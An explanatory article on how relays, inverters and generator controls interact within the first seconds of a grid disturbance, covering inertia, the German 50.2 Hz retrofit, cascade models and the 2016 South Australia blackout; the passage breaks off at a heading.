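# Subsecond interactions among automated controllers and inverters in power grids

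## How a grid is controlled in the first seconds after a fault

A power grid is a network of generators, lines and loads controlled by automatic devices. When lightning strikes a line or a power station fails, relays, inverters and generator controls respond within fractions of a second, before operators can act. In several large disturbances since 2016, including blackouts in South Australia and in Spain and Portugal, many of these devices reacted to the same event at once or to one another, and the loss of supply grew far beyond the first failure. Understanding these events requires some physics of alternating current and some knowledge of the two very different kinds of machine that feed a grid.

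### Alternating current and the balance of power

Nearly all large grids carry alternating current, which reverses direction many times a second. Its frequency, the number of full cycles per second, is nominally 60 hertz (Hz) in North America and 50 Hz in Europe and Australia. Frequency averaged over a few seconds is practically the same everywhere on one connected grid. Voltage, the electrical pressure that drives current through a circuit, varies from place to place. It drops where nearby loads draw heavily and collapses close to a fault (a short circuit on the network).

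Power in such a circuit has two parts. Active power does useful work, such as heating rooms and turning motors. Reactive power flows back and forth between the source and the magnetic and electric fields of lines, transformers and motors, so it does no net work over a cycle. It still matters a great deal to grid operators because a plant raises the voltage around it by supplying reactive power and lowers that voltage by absorbing it.

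Active power moves along a line when the voltage waves at the two ends are slightly out of step. For high-voltage lines, *Multi-time-scale Control of Power Systems* (Dall'Anese, Simpson-Porco et al., 2026) approximates this power as p = b × (θ₁ − θ₂), where θ₁ and θ₂ are the angles of the two waves within their cycles and b is a constant of the line. Any device that has to feed a controlled amount of power into the grid therefore needs to match the angle of the voltage at its terminals, and much of what goes wrong in the first tenth of a second after a fault starts with that angle.

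A grid's wires store almost no energy, so the supply of power must match what customers draw at every instant. When a large power station disconnects, demand stays the same. On a conventional grid, the missing energy comes from the rotors of the generators still running.

### Inertia and the rate of change of frequency

A synchronous generator is a heavy magnetised rotor that steam, gas or water turns inside a set of coils. The rotor's speed sets the frequency of the voltage, and electromagnetic forces hold all the synchronous generators on a grid in step. If one fails, the others immediately deliver more electrical power than their turbines put in, without any controller acting. The extra energy comes from the kinetic energy of their rotors, which slow down, and the grid frequency falls with them. Engineers call this stored kinetic energy inertia, and a generator contributes the same amount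 at part load as at full load, as long as it is spinning in step with the grid.

How fast the frequency falls follows from the formula for kinetic energy, E = ½Iω², where I is the rotor's moment of inertia and ω its speed. Draining energy at a rate ΔP changes the speed at a rate of ΔP × ω / (2E), and frequency is proportional to speed. The initial rate of change of frequency (RoCoF) is therefore

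RoCoF = ΔP × f₀ / (2 × E)

where ΔP is the power lost, f₀ the nominal frequency and E the kinetic energy stored in all the machines still connected.

A hypothetical 50 Hz grid loses a 1-gigawatt plant, and its remaining rotors store 250 gigawatt-seconds of energy. A gigawatt-second is the energy that one gigawatt delivers in one second. The frequency starts to fall at 1 × 50 / (2 × 250) = 0.1 Hz per second. If nothing else responds, it reaches 49 Hz in ten seconds, and the grid automatically starts disconnecting customers. If solar plants had displaced most of the rotating machines, leaving only 50 gigawatt-seconds, the frequency would fall at 0.5 Hz per second and reach 49 Hz in two seconds.

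*Inertia and the Power Grid* (Denholm, Mai and colleagues, 2020) works through an example of a 60 Hz grid where thirty 1,000-megawatt generators meet 30,000 megawatts of demand. When one fails, each of the other 29 supplies about 34 extra megawatts from the energy stored in its rotor. Together the 29 rotors store about 115 gigawatt-seconds, so the frequency falls at 0.26 Hz per second and reaches 59.5 Hz in about two seconds. If the grid lost 2,000 megawatts instead, the frequency would reach 59.5 Hz in about one second. The British system operator has used the same calculation to set a working minimum for stored energy, according to *An Analysis of the August 9th 2019 GB Transmission System Frequency Incident* (MacIver, Bell and Nedd, 2021). Below about 200 gigawatt-seconds, the operator may start to limit the size of the largest plant it could lose at once, because a 1,000-megawatt loss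 would then lower the frequency at 0.125 Hz per second, fast enough to trip some older relays on small generators.

The formula gives only the initial rate of change of frequency. Many industrial motors draw less power as they slow, and in Denholm and colleagues' example, this effect and the motors' inertia delay the fall to 59.5 Hz by about 0.4 seconds. The formula also treats the grid as one big rotor, but over short intervals the frequency can differ between locations. Dall'Anese and colleagues reproduce a recording of a European generator outage in December 2004 in which the frequencies in Switzerland and Greece swung out of phase. A relay in one substation responds to the local rate of change, which can briefly be faster or slower than the average.

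Inertia slows the fall in frequency but cannot stop it. Governors, the controls that open a turbine's valves when its speed drops, stop the fall. In the same worked example, governors begin to raise output a little over 0.5 seconds after the failure and halt the fall at about 3 seconds, with the frequency still slightly above 59.6 Hz. They cannot act much faster because steam and water take time to move. Typical units add between 0.3 and 2 percent of their capacity per second. A grid with slow governors needs a lot of inertia to slow the fall until they respond, but faster sources of power reduce that need.

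### How an inverter follows the grid

Solar panels and batteries produce direct current, and most modern wind turbines also feed the grid through power electronics. The inverter that connects them to the grid produces alternating current by rapid switching, with no heavy rotor turning in step with the grid's frequency. NERC, which sets reliability standards for North American grids, explains in *An Introduction to Inverter-Based Resources on the Bulk Power System* (2023) that a synchronous generator is driven by the physical properties of the machine, while an inverter is driven by power electronics and software. Lara, Henriquez-Auba and colleagues (2023) show in *Revisiting Power Systems Time-domain Simulation Methods and Models* how this affects timing. Engineers tune a generator's controls to the pace of the machine's physical processes, so fast and slow behaviour separate naturally. In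 an inverter, they depend on the control loops the designer chooses.

Almost all the inverters on large grids were of the grid-following type when the tutorial *Dynamics and Stability of Power Systems* appeared. Such an inverter needs an existing voltage wave to work from. Ali and Pandey (2026), in *Tutorial: Grid-Following Inverter for Electrical Power Grid*, set out the control sequence, which runs continuously:

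1. **Measure the voltage.** Sensors sample the voltage on the three phases where the plant meets the grid. Software converts the three waves into two numbers, d and q, which describe the voltage relative to the inverter's current estimate of the grid angle.
2. **Estimate the angle.** If the estimate is right, the whole voltage appears in d, and q is zero. Any other value of q is an error signal. The phase-locked loop filters that signal, turns it into a correction to its frequency estimate, and accumulates the frequency over time to get a new angle, which brings q back towards zero.
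3. **Set the current.** A power controller compares the plant's active and reactive output with their targets and calculates the current that would meet them. A faster inner controller compares that figure with the actual current and works out what voltage the inverter must produce to close the gap.
4. **Switch the transistors.** The transistors turn on and off thousands of times a second, and the controller varies the width of the pulses so that their average traces the voltage it has just calculated.

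The sequence works well as long as the angle is right, because the d and q parts of the current then independently control active and reactive power, respectively. The tutorial's equations show how this control fails when the angle is wrong. Active power is 3/2 × (v_d × i_d + v_q × i_q), and reactive power is 3/2 × (v_d × i_q − v_q × i_d), where v is voltage and i is current. Suppose a line switches out and the local voltage angle jumps by 30 degrees while the inverter is sending only active current. Then v_q is nonzero until the phase-locked loop catches up. If the voltage is otherwise unchanged, active power drops to 87 percent of its original value and reactive power equal to half the original active power appears, even though nothing in the plant has broken. The jump can also cause a brief, false frequency reading.

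Manufacturers also program inverters to support the grid. One common function changes active power in proportion to a frequency deviation, and another changes reactive power in proportion to a voltage deviation. Each has a dead band so that the inverter ignores small deviations. Denholm and colleagues report that a solar plant held below its maximum can move across its full range in less than a second after detecting a disturbance. They conclude that such speed can largely replace inertia, and that falling inertia poses no serious barrier to wind and solar in most of the United States. The argument seems sound for the loss of one large plant with no other disturbance, because the sooner replacement power arrives, the less stored energy the grid needs in the meantime. It assumes that the inverters measure the disturbance correctly and stay connected through it.

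The alternative is a grid-forming inverter, which maintains its own voltage and frequency, as a rotating generator does. NERC's *White Paper Grid Forming Technology* defines this type by its main objective of keeping an internal voltage constant or nearly constant in the first moments after a disturbance.

### What protection is for, and how it can do harm

A protection relay measures voltage, current or frequency and opens a circuit breaker when the reading passes a set limit. It is meant to cut off a fault before the current burns equipment or endangers people, while leaving the rest of the grid running. *Impact of Inverter-Based Resources on the Protection of the Electrical Grid* (Slane and Mate, 2026) describes the main types. Overcurrent relays respond to a surge of current, and voltage relays respond to an abnormal voltage. A distance relay divides voltage by current to estimate how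 far along the line the fault is, so that it can act only on faults in its own stretch. Differential relays compare readings at two places.

Many of these schemes depend on synchronous generators, which supply four to seven times their rated current during a short circuit, according to a webinar by NREL, the American renewable energy laboratory. An inverter's transistors would overheat at that level. Its controls typically limit the current to twice the rated value or less, as Slane and Mate note. A relay that relies on a surge to detect a fault may therefore miss it.

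The thin thermal margin is also why inverters protect themselves so readily. During a voltage dip, an inverter may ride through (stay connected and keep operating), enter momentary cessation (stay connected but stop injecting current), or trip (disconnect). For small generators on local networks, the American standard IEEE 1547 requires the plant to stop feeding the grid within 0.16 seconds if voltage falls below 50 percent or rises above 120 percent of its nominal value.

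For the owner of a single plant, tripping early is usually the cheaper choice, because a few minutes of lost output cost less than a destroyed inverter. But it can make the disturbance worse for the rest of the grid. Suppose the invented grid with 50 gigawatt-seconds of rotor energy is already short by 1,000 megawatts, and its frequency is falling at 0.5 Hz per second. If solar plants totalling another 1,000 megawatts disconnect to protect their equipment, the rate doubles to 1 Hz per second. If the second loss is a synchronous generator instead, the grid also loses the energy in its rotor, and the frequency falls even faster. Tripping also ends the plant's help with voltage. If the plant had been absorbing reactive power, it was holding the local voltage down, so the voltage rises when it trips, perhaps past the limit on a neighbouring plant's relay.

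A large grid can tolerate an overly sensitive setting at one small plant more easily than the same setting in thousands of inverters that all detect the same dip. For this reason, NERC calls its industry's practice of examining each generator's effect separately "increasingly obsolete".

When generation has fallen too far short of demand, the remaining defence is load shedding. Relays disconnect blocks of customers in stages as the frequency drops, until demand matches supply. The first stage comes at 59.5 Hz in most of the United States, 59.3 Hz in Texas, and 48.8 Hz in Britain. Load shedding is imprecise, and rooftop panels and other small generators have made it more so, because a relay that disconnects a district also disconnects the generators there. When Britain shed load in August 2019, the operator counted 931 megawatts of disconnected demand. MacIver and colleagues fitted a model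 to the recorded frequency and found a net relief of only about 330 megawatts. If both figures are correct, roughly 600 megawatts of small generation went offline with the customers.

### Which device acts when

The table below lists these actions roughly in order of speed. The first two rows give no exact figure because their speed depends on the designer's tuning, which differs between products. Load shedding has no fixed time either, because it starts when the frequency reaches a set limit.

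| Action | Time after the disturbance | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Inverter current control | Well under a second; depends on tuning | Dall'Anese and colleagues; Lara and colleagues |
| Phase-locked loop | Well under a second; depends on tuning | Dall'Anese and colleagues; Lara and colleagues |
| Fault clearance | 0.070 and 0.074 seconds at the two ends of a British 400-kilovolt line | MacIver and colleagues |
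| Relay delays | 0.1 seconds in a model of RoCoF relays; at most 0.16 seconds for small generators at extreme voltages | MacIver and colleagues; Slane and Mate |
| Fast battery response | Starts within 0.5 seconds under British contracts | MacIver and colleagues |
| Load shedding | About 2 seconds in the 30-generator example with no other response; about 76 seconds in Britain in 2019 | Denholm and colleagues; MacIver and colleagues |
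| Generator governors | Start after about 0.5 seconds and halt the fall at about 3 seconds in the same example; British contracts allow 10 seconds for full delivery | Denholm and colleagues; MacIver and colleagues |
| Central automatic control of generator output | Tens of seconds to minutes | Dall'Anese and colleagues |
| Control-room operator | From about 30 seconds, when the British operator began to call on reserve plants in 2019 | MacIver and colleagues |

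The operator's figure of 30 seconds somewhat overstates the human role. That is when the operator started sending instructions, and the reserve plants receiving them did not have to deliver for at least 20 minutes. Until then, the operator influences events through decisions made hours or years earlier, such as how much reserve to buy and what relay settings to allow.

Grid engineers have long relied on the gaps between these time scales. Dall'Anese and colleagues call this separation the foundation of large-grid operation, because it lets engineers stabilise the frequency, restore it and minimise cost as separate problems. The processes in the lower rows of the table are still separate in this way, but those in the upper rows overlap in the first half-second, when a breaker is clearing the fault while phase-locked loops are still settling and relays are already timing their delays. The usual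 simplified model assumes that an inverter's inner loops settle instantly. Dall'Anese and colleagues warn that this model cannot describe the inverter losing and regaining its lock on the grid, or control loops disturbing one another where the grid is weak. Studying that half-second requires simulating the devices and the network together in detail, and for a realistic transmission grid such a model can easily have tens of thousands of variables.

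## Three ways in which automatic devices affect a grid together

When a grid loses far more generation than the original fault disconnected, the extra loss may have happened in three ways. Many devices may have reacted separately to the same fault, one plant's trip may have pushed the next past its limit, or control loops may have worked against each other through the network. The difference matters for prevention because a change that stops one plant from tripping another won't help if each plant trips in response to the fault itself.

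In a common-cause response, many devices react in the same way to one disturbance without affecting one another. The test is to replay the event, usually in a simulation, with device A held at its earlier output. If device B still trips, A's trip did not cause B's.

In a trip cascade, each trip changes voltage, frequency or power flow enough to cause the next. In the same replay, keeping A connected now keeps B connected too. Sometimes either of two earlier trips would have been enough to trip B, so preventing only one of them doesn't keep B connected. A careful test therefore also prevents earlier trips in groups.

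A control interaction is feedback between control loops through the network, often seen as a growing or sustained oscillation. It can occur without any device tripping, so the test for it is to hold one controller's output constant. If the oscillation dies away when only controller A's output is held constant, and also when only controller B's is, the two controllers were sustaining it together. If it continues while B's output is held constant, B was only responding to it.

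### One threshold in hundreds of thousands of inverters

A common-cause response becomes large when many devices share a setting. The best-known case is the German "50.2 hertz problem". Until 2011, Germany required generators on low-voltage networks to disconnect when the frequency reached 50.2 Hz. *Dispersed Generation Impact on CE Region Security* (2014), a study by ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, explains why such rules existed. Engineers had designed these networks for customers who only consumed power, and a generator that kept feeding a section cut off from the main grid could endanger people. An abnormal frequency served as a sign that a section had been cut off.

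The rule was harmless for any one rooftop. FNN's *Study on the 50.2Hz Problem* (2011), from a German forum on network technology, counted about 315,000 solar units that needed a new setting, with a total capacity of about 9 gigawatts, or less than 30 kilowatts each on average. BMWi's *Grid-related ancillary services*, a web page from the German economics ministry, also puts the capacity that could shut down simultaneously at about 9 gigawatts, against a balancing reserve of 3 gigawatts for the whole continental grid. ENTSO-E's *Assessment of the System Security with Respect to Disconnection Rules* (2012) gives a higher figure for Germany, about 14 gigawatts. FNN left out systems of 10 kilowatts or less and those from before September 2005, which may explain part of the difference.

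Disconnecting some generation at 50.2 Hz is the right response, since a high frequency means that supply exceeds demand. The danger was that too much would disconnect. Suppose a surplus of 2 gigawatts drives the frequency up to 50.2 Hz on a sunny day. If 9 gigawatts of solar power then disconnect, instead of the 2 gigawatts needed to restore the balance, the grid is left with a shortage of 7 gigawatts, more than twice the reserve.

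The inverters overshoot because they are all set to trip before any disconnection has affected the frequency. Döring, Beier and colleagues (2018), in *Einordnung des Verhaltens dezentraler Erzeugungsanlagen bei Frequenzabweichungen*, assumed that a typical solar plant disconnects 190 milliseconds after the frequency passes the threshold. If the frequency stays above 50.2 Hz for that long, every inverter detects the excess while all the others are still running. A slow drift in frequency is less dangerous. ENTSO-E expected that, in that case, small differences in measurement and delay would spread the trips out, so that some plants would disconnect early enough to keep the rest from tripping.

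Ordinary failures did not raise the frequency to 50.2 Hz. According to ENTSO-E's 2012 assessment, the sudden loss of a cable exporting 2,000 megawatts raised it by about 0.135 Hz. In a larger disturbance in November 2006, the continental grid split into three parts, and the frequency in the part with surplus power rose above 50.2 Hz. Wind farms disconnected and reconnected around that frequency, which brought some areas close to collapse. ENTSO-E judged that the same split would have caused a total blackout with the solar capacity of 2012, although it had not yet simulated the solar plants in detail.

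New German solar plants have followed better rules since 2011. For older plants, the government issued an ordinance in July 2012, Gesetze im Internet's *Verordnung zur Gewährleistung der technischen Sicherheit und Systemstabilität des Elektrizitätsversorgungsnetzes* (2012). Its default is a setting that reduces an inverter's output gradually as the frequency rises. If this would require replacing the inverter, the network operator must instead give it a fixed shut-off frequency between 50.25 and 51.00 Hz, and must spread these frequencies evenly over the affected capacity in each control area. Inverters that cannot use even this setting are exempt, as are most small rooftop systems. The deadlines ran from August 2013 for the largest plants to December 2014 for the smallest.

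The ordinance allows sixteen shut-off frequencies, 0.05 Hz apart. If all 9 gigawatts used them evenly, the plants would disconnect in blocks of about 0.56 gigawatts, and each disconnection would reduce the surplus and make the next one less likely. This works only if the frequency rises slowly enough for each block to disconnect before the next threshold is reached. With a delay of 190 milliseconds, the limit is about 0.26 Hz per second. Döring and colleagues point out that the ordinance does not define the delay, so it is unclear how the staggered plants would behave in a real disturbance.

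FNN had estimated that the solar retrofit would cost 65 to 175 million euros. Döring and colleagues report that it was complete by the end of 2018 and covered about 500,000 plants totalling 14.5 gigawatts. They estimated that low-voltage plants feeding in 2.65 to 3.35 gigawatts still had critical settings, close to the 3.16 gigawatts that ENTSO-E allowed Germany. The news service Clean Energy Wire reports that staged disconnection has been mandatory for solar inverters across Europe since 2018. Germany also had the reverse problem. According to BMWi, 27 gigawatts of wind, biomass and other plants would have shut down when the frequency fell to 49.5 Hz, just when their power was most needed.

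### The gain of a trip cascade

In a trip cascade, the number of devices with the same setting matters less than how strongly each trip affects the rest of the grid. A simple model expresses this as a gain, g: each megawatt lost causes g further megawatts to trip. An initial loss of ΔP then causes a second loss of g × ΔP, which causes a third of g² × ΔP, and so on. If g is below 1, the sum is

Total loss = ΔP × (1 + g + g² + g³ + …) = ΔP / (1 − g)

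If the initial loss is 1,000 megawatts and g = 0.3, the next three losses are 300, 90 and 27 megawatts, and the total reaches about 1,430. With g = 0.9, they are 900, 810 and 729 megawatts, and the total reaches 10,000. Raising g from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles the total to 20,000 megawatts. When g reaches 1, each loss is as large as the one before, and the cascade continues until nothing is left to trip or something else, such as load shedding, stops it.

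Each real relay trips at a discrete threshold, so the generation that disconnects is not proportional to the initial loss. According to ENTSO-E's 2014 inventory, about 400 megawatts of small generation on the continental grid would disconnect at 49.6 Hz and about 7,100 megawatts at 49.5 Hz, even assuming that the planned retrofits went ahead. The gain is therefore much larger for a loss that lowers the frequency to 49.5 Hz than for a slightly smaller loss that leaves it just above that threshold.

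The gain also changes as the cascade proceeds. It can rise as synchronous generators trip, because the grid loses their inertia and the remaining lines may have to carry more power. Load shedding can lower it. A value of g measured in a small disturbance may therefore be of little use for predicting g in a large one.

### Cascades as random processes

Ian Dobson, Benjamin Carreras and David Newman developed a probabilistic version of this idea to explain large blackouts. Their 2003 paper, *A probabilistic loading-dependent model of cascading failure and possible implications for blackouts*, introduced CASCADE, a model with n identical components whose initial loads are drawn uniformly at random from a range. When a component's load exceeds its limit, the component fails and adds a fixed load to each of the others. "Failure" here includes an ordinary trip.

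In a grid with n components, an added load equal to a fraction p of the range pushes about n × p more components over their limits. With 1,000 components and p = 0.0009, each failure causes 0.9 more on average. This estimate assumes that the loads are spread out. If all the components were just below their limits, a single failure would make the rest fail at once, much as happens when devices share a threshold.

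*A branching process approximation to cascading load-dependent system failure* (Dobson, Carreras and Newman, 2004) shows that CASCADE with many components behaves much like a branching process, in which each failure independently causes a random number of others. If the disturbance causes θ failures on average and each failure causes λ more, the average total number of failures is θ / (1 − λ), which is the gain formula with λ in place of g.

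The random version also gives the spread of outcomes around that average. For a cascade that starts with one failure, the probability of exactly r failures in total is

P(r) = (rλ)^(r−1) × e^(−rλ) / r!

when λ is at most 1. With λ = 0.9 the average total is ten failures, yet in 41 percent of cases the first failure causes no others. Even with λ = 1.1, about 82 percent of such cascades die out by themselves, while the rest grow until they have consumed most of the system. A grid can therefore come through many faults unharmed with a gain close to 1 or above it, and its operators would get little warning.

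At λ = 1, the probability of a large cascade of r failures falls only as r^(−3/2). If the cost of a blackout is proportional to the number of failures, a cascade 100 times larger still contributes a tenth as much risk. Dobson and colleagues therefore proposed that operators keep λ below a set limit less than 1, as well as guarding against the most likely sequences of failures. They noted that this generally means carrying less power on the lines, which costs money.

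How close real grids are to λ = 1 is uncertain. Fifteen years of North American blackout data show a similarly slow decline, and the 2004 paper puts the exponent roughly between −2 and −1. Carreras and others conjectured that grids drive themselves towards the critical point, but *Distribution of blackouts in the power grid* (2020) objects that nobody has clearly explained how. The blackout data alone cannot settle how close grids are, because in the model of *Heavy tails in dynamic flow networks* (2026) the exponent depends on how one measures the cost of a cascade.

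*The statistical spread of transmission outages on a fast protection time scale* (Dobson, Maldonado and Anitescu, 2024) gives more direct evidence on fast cascades. It groups automatic line outages that began in the same minute, using 19 years of records from the Bonneville Power Administration in the north-western United States and 12 years from New York. In both networks, 93 percent of the groups contained a single line, and only 1 to 2 percent contained three or more. A group with twice as many lines was about 6 percent as likely, compared with 35 percent for large cascades in a branching process at λ = 1. Protection evidently stops most line outages from spreading quickly in these two networks. The data cover only lines, so they cannot show how readily one inverter's trip causes another's.

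### Two controllers that are stable only when alone

A control interaction can arise between controllers that both work as designed. Suppose a plant controller measures the voltage at regular steps and corrects it by 1.2 times the error. If the voltage is 100 volts too high, the controller lowers it by 120 volts, which leaves it 20 volts too low. At the next step it is 4 volts too high, then 0.8 volts too low. Each step multiplies the error by 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, so the voltage settles quickly.

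Now a second plant with an identical controller connects at the same point. Both controllers measure the voltage as 100 volts too high, and each lowers it by 120 volts. The voltage is then 140 volts too low, then 196 volts too high, then about 274 volts too low. With both controllers acting, each step multiplies the error by 1 − 2.4 = −1.4, so the oscillation grows until the controllers reach their limits or a relay trips. Either controller would pass a test on its own, and holding either one's output fixed would stop the oscillation.

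The pair fails because each controller acts on a measurement that does not yet include the other's correction. If the controllers took turns, the first would multiply the error by −0.2 and the second would multiply what remained by the same factor, leaving 4 percent of the original error.

More generally, if N identical controllers each correct k times the error at the same moment, they multiply the error by 1 − Nk, so the group is stable only if Nk is less than 2. With k = 0.6, three plants are stable, and adding a fourth makes the group unstable. The value of k depends on system strength. On a grid where the same change in reactive power moves the voltage twice as far, the original controller would correct 2.4 times the error and be unstable even on its own. Real controllers differ in speed and filter their measurements, so engineers need detailed models to find the limit for a real group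 of plants.

### Mixed events and the limits of recordings

Large events rarely fit one definition throughout. ENTSO-E's 2014 study describes a sequence in which plants set to disconnect at 50.2 Hz do so together, and the frequency then falls through lower thresholds, such as 49.8 Hz, where other plants disconnect. The trips within each group have a common cause, but the step between the two groups is a cascade, because the plants at 49.8 Hz would have stayed connected if those at 50.2 Hz had. Britain similarly had a second wave of trips in 2019, when small generators disconnected because earlier losses had made the frequency fall.

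Oscillations can also set off trips. McCann, Mhawesh and Canas Rivera (2026), in *Causal Discovery for Resiliency-Prioritized Transmission Expansion Planning in Power Systems*, simulated a small grid in which the outage of one circuit leaves an oscillation poorly damped, so it dies away too slowly. A grid-following plant also enters momentary cessation, and the remaining circuit then overloads. If that circuit trips, the customers it supplies lose power. In their simulation, better damping together with voltage support interrupts this sequence, but raising the circuit's permitted load does not.

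Recordings of real events often don't establish the order in which things happened. Utility outage records commonly give times to the nearest minute, and about 300 successive trips with a delay of 190 milliseconds fit into one minute. Dobson, Maldonado and Anitescu point out that lightning can cause several faults within that time, and an earthquake caused one of the large groups in their data. The records group outages from such shared causes with outages that spread from line to line. *Revisiting and modeling power-law distributions in empirical outage data of power systems* (2023) warns that results for shorter times may be unreliable because the databases round to one minute or one hour.

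Faster recorders help, but the order in which generators trip does not prove that one trip caused the next. Where Döring and colleagues lacked measured delays, they assumed 190 milliseconds for solar plants, 200 for wind and 500 for other small generators. With these delays, generators responding to the same frequency excursion would trip one after another and look like a cascade. Similarly, a plant whose output swings strongly during an oscillation may be following a disturbance from elsewhere.

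A recording also shows only what happened, but the tests depend on what would have happened if one device had behaved differently, so investigators have to use a model. McCann and colleagues found that raw field data rarely meet the assumptions of their statistical method for finding causes. They applied it to simulation data instead, and proposed checking the underlying models against field measurements first. The resulting claims about cause and effect hold for the grid only as far as the model reproduces the grid's behaviour.

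## Limits on repeated ride-through: the 2016 South Australia blackout

On the afternoon of 28 September 2016, a storm caused a series of faults on South Australia's grid, and the whole state lost power about 90 seconds after the first fault. In the last seconds before the blackout, nine wind farms sharply cut their output. At eight of them, turbines had ridden through several voltage dips as designed and then stopped, because a protection setting limited the number of dips they would ride through in a short period. Neither the grid operator nor the owner of four of the wind farms knew that the setting existed.

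### A limit that depends on earlier dips

The Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO), which runs the grid of eastern and south-eastern Australia, published its final report on the blackout, *Black System South Australia 28 September 2016*, in 2017. The report explains that a wind turbine switches into a ride-through mode when the voltage at its terminals falls below a threshold, which in South Australia is between 80 and 90 percent of normal. A curve of voltage against time shows which dips the turbine can survive. For example, one commercial turbine can stay connected for 300 milliseconds at 5 percent of normal voltage.

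That curve describes a single dip. Many turbines also count how often they have entered ride-through mode within a set period, and stop running if the count passes a limit. Suppose the limit is two dips in 120 seconds. If dips occur at 0, 50 and 110 seconds, the turbine stops at the third. If the third comes at 130 seconds, the first no longer counts and the turbine keeps running. A turbine's response to a dip therefore depends on how many others it has recently ridden through. Some data-centre power supplies have a similar counter.

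Manufacturers set the limit for thermal and mechanical reasons. During a voltage dip, a turbine cannot deliver its full power to the grid, but the wind keeps driving the blades. Modern turbines turn some of the surplus energy into heat in "dump resistors", which then need time to cool. Repeated dips also strain the drive train and the tower.

The number of dips is only a rough measure of heat or strain, because a shallow dip counts as much as a deep one. AEMO notes that the number of dips a turbine can withstand depends on their depth and length. For example, a design might allow ten dips if each lasts no more than 200 milliseconds and lowers the voltage by no more than 20 percent.

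### Six dips in ninety seconds

Just before the storm hit the lines, South Australia was using 1,826 megawatts. Wind farms in the state supplied 883 megawatts, gas generators supplied 330, and two links from Victoria supplied 613. The larger link, the Heywood interconnector, was a pair of alternating-current lines that kept South Australia synchronised with the rest of the grid. The smaller one, Murraylink, carries direct current, so it cannot do this.

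Tornadoes with winds of 190 to 260 kilometres per hour then damaged three transmission lines at places about 170 kilometres apart. Davenport is a large substation in the north of the state, near most of the damage. The timeline below follows AEMO's recordings.

| Time | Event | Voltage at Davenport |
|---|---|---|
| 16:16:46 | Fault on a lower-voltage line in Adelaide, which reconnects automatically | 85% |
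| 16:17:33 | Fault on the Brinkworth–Templers West line, which stays disconnected | 60% |
| 16:17:59 | Fault on the Davenport–Belalie line, which reconnects automatically | 40% |
| 16:18:08 | Second fault on the Davenport–Belalie line, which stays disconnected; most turbines at five wind farms stop | 40% |
| 16:18:13 | Fault on the Davenport–Mt Lock line | 40% |
| 16:18:14 | The Davenport–Mt Lock line reconnects while still faulty and trips again | 40% |
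| 16:18:15.1 | Turbines at three more wind farms stop, and a ninth wind farm drops to zero | |
| 16:18:15.8 | The Heywood interconnector trips | |
| 16:18:16 | The state loses all supply | |

Protection relays cleared every fault in the expected 80 to 120 milliseconds, and the turbines could have ridden through any single voltage dip. The wind farms responded differently because they had different limits on the number of dips they would ride through.

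| Wind farms | Dips allowed in 120 seconds | Dips counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallett, Hallett Hill, North Brown Hill, The Bluff, Clements Gap | 2 | 3 | Lost about 198 MW |
| Hornsdale, Snowtown North, Snowtown South | 5 | 6 | Lost about 194 MW |
| Mt Millar | No counter | 5 | Lost about 65 MW |
| Waterloo | 10 | 6 | Stayed connected |
| Canunda, Lake Bonney 2 and 3 | 10 | 0 or 1 | Stayed connected |
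| Lake Bonney 1 | Not confirmed | 0 | Stayed connected |

The voltage threshold mattered as well as the limit. The Federal Court judgment by Besanko (2022), in *Australian Energy Regulator v AGL HP 1 Pty Ltd*, covers the first four wind farms in the table, where turbines entered ride-through mode when voltage fell below 80 percent. The first dip was too mild to trigger this mode, but the next three triggered it within 35 seconds, and 84 turbines stopped. A few turbines at the same wind farms stayed connected because the voltage at their own terminals had fallen below the threshold only twice.

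Mt Millar's turbines instead stopped injecting current whenever the voltage fell below 80 percent, and afterwards restored their output at only 8 megawatts per second. They therefore needed about eight seconds to return to their earlier output of 67 megawatts, and the last two dips left them too little time to recover fully.

The nine wind farms lost 456 megawatts in less than seven seconds. High winds and other turbine protection accounted for about 40 megawatts. The counters accounted for roughly 350 megawatts, which is what remains after also subtracting Mt Millar's loss. The wind farms that stayed connected were also briefly producing 42 megawatts less than before, as is normal just after a dip.

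### From the interconnector to the blackout

The Heywood interconnector made up for the missing power automatically. Its flow rose from about 510 megawatts to about 890, and the angle between the voltages of South Australia and Victoria widened. The power a line carries rises with this angle only up to about 90 degrees. Beyond that, the line carries less power as the angle widens, so the generators on the two sides pull further out of step and the voltage between them collapses.

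About 700 milliseconds after the last wind farms stopped, relays on the interconnector detected that the two sides had lost synchronism and separated them. The relays responded to a combination of high current and low voltage. The lines were not overloaded, since each could carry about 750 megavolt-amperes for 15 minutes and the two lines together were carrying 1,060. AEMO judged that the relays had worked correctly, because leaving the two sides connected could have damaged equipment and spread the disturbance.

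South Australia was now short of 966 megawatts, made up of the 456 from the wind farms and the 510 it had been importing through Heywood before the faults. Its generators stored only about 3,000 megawatt-seconds of energy in their rotors. AEMO estimates that the frequency fell at about 6 Hz per second. The simple formula for this rate gives about 8, but it leaves out the energy in customers' motors. AEMO also warns that sudden jumps in voltage angle may have distorted some frequency readings.

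Load shedding was supposed to begin at 49 Hz and finish by 47.5 Hz. Its relays and circuit breakers take 150 to 250 milliseconds to act, but at 6 Hz per second the frequency falls from 49 to 47 Hz in a third of a second. Australian rules do not require generators to stay connected below 47 Hz. The three gas units at Torrens Island disconnected about half a second after the interconnector did. Some customers may have lost supply through load shedding before then, but the available records are too coarse to show how many.

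Earlier separations had turned out much better. AEMO lists three in which South Australia lost a similar amount of generation and the Heywood interconnector tripped.

| Date | Generation lost | Energy in rotors | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 December 1999 | 520 MW | 10,693 MW-seconds | Load shedding stopped the fall |
| 8 March 2004 | 480 MW | 7,617 MW-seconds | Load shedding stopped the fall |
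| 14 March 2005 | 465 MW | 11,127 MW-seconds | Load shedding stopped the fall |
| 28 September 2016 | 456 MW | 3,000 MW-seconds | Blackout |

AEMO calls the low inertia the key difference. In AEMO's simulations, load shedding could reliably save the separated grid when frequency fell by up to 3 Hz per second, but had little chance above 4. More inertia might still not have been enough in 2016. Even if load shedding had disconnected 60 percent of demand in time, about 800 megawatts of demand would have remained. The gas generators, Murraylink and the surviving wind farms had been supplying roughly that much just before the separation, but their output was swinging widely, and AEMO doubted that the wind farms could have stayed connected to such a weak grid. It concluded that the blackout was inevitable once the interconnector had tripped.

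### Common cause, then cascade

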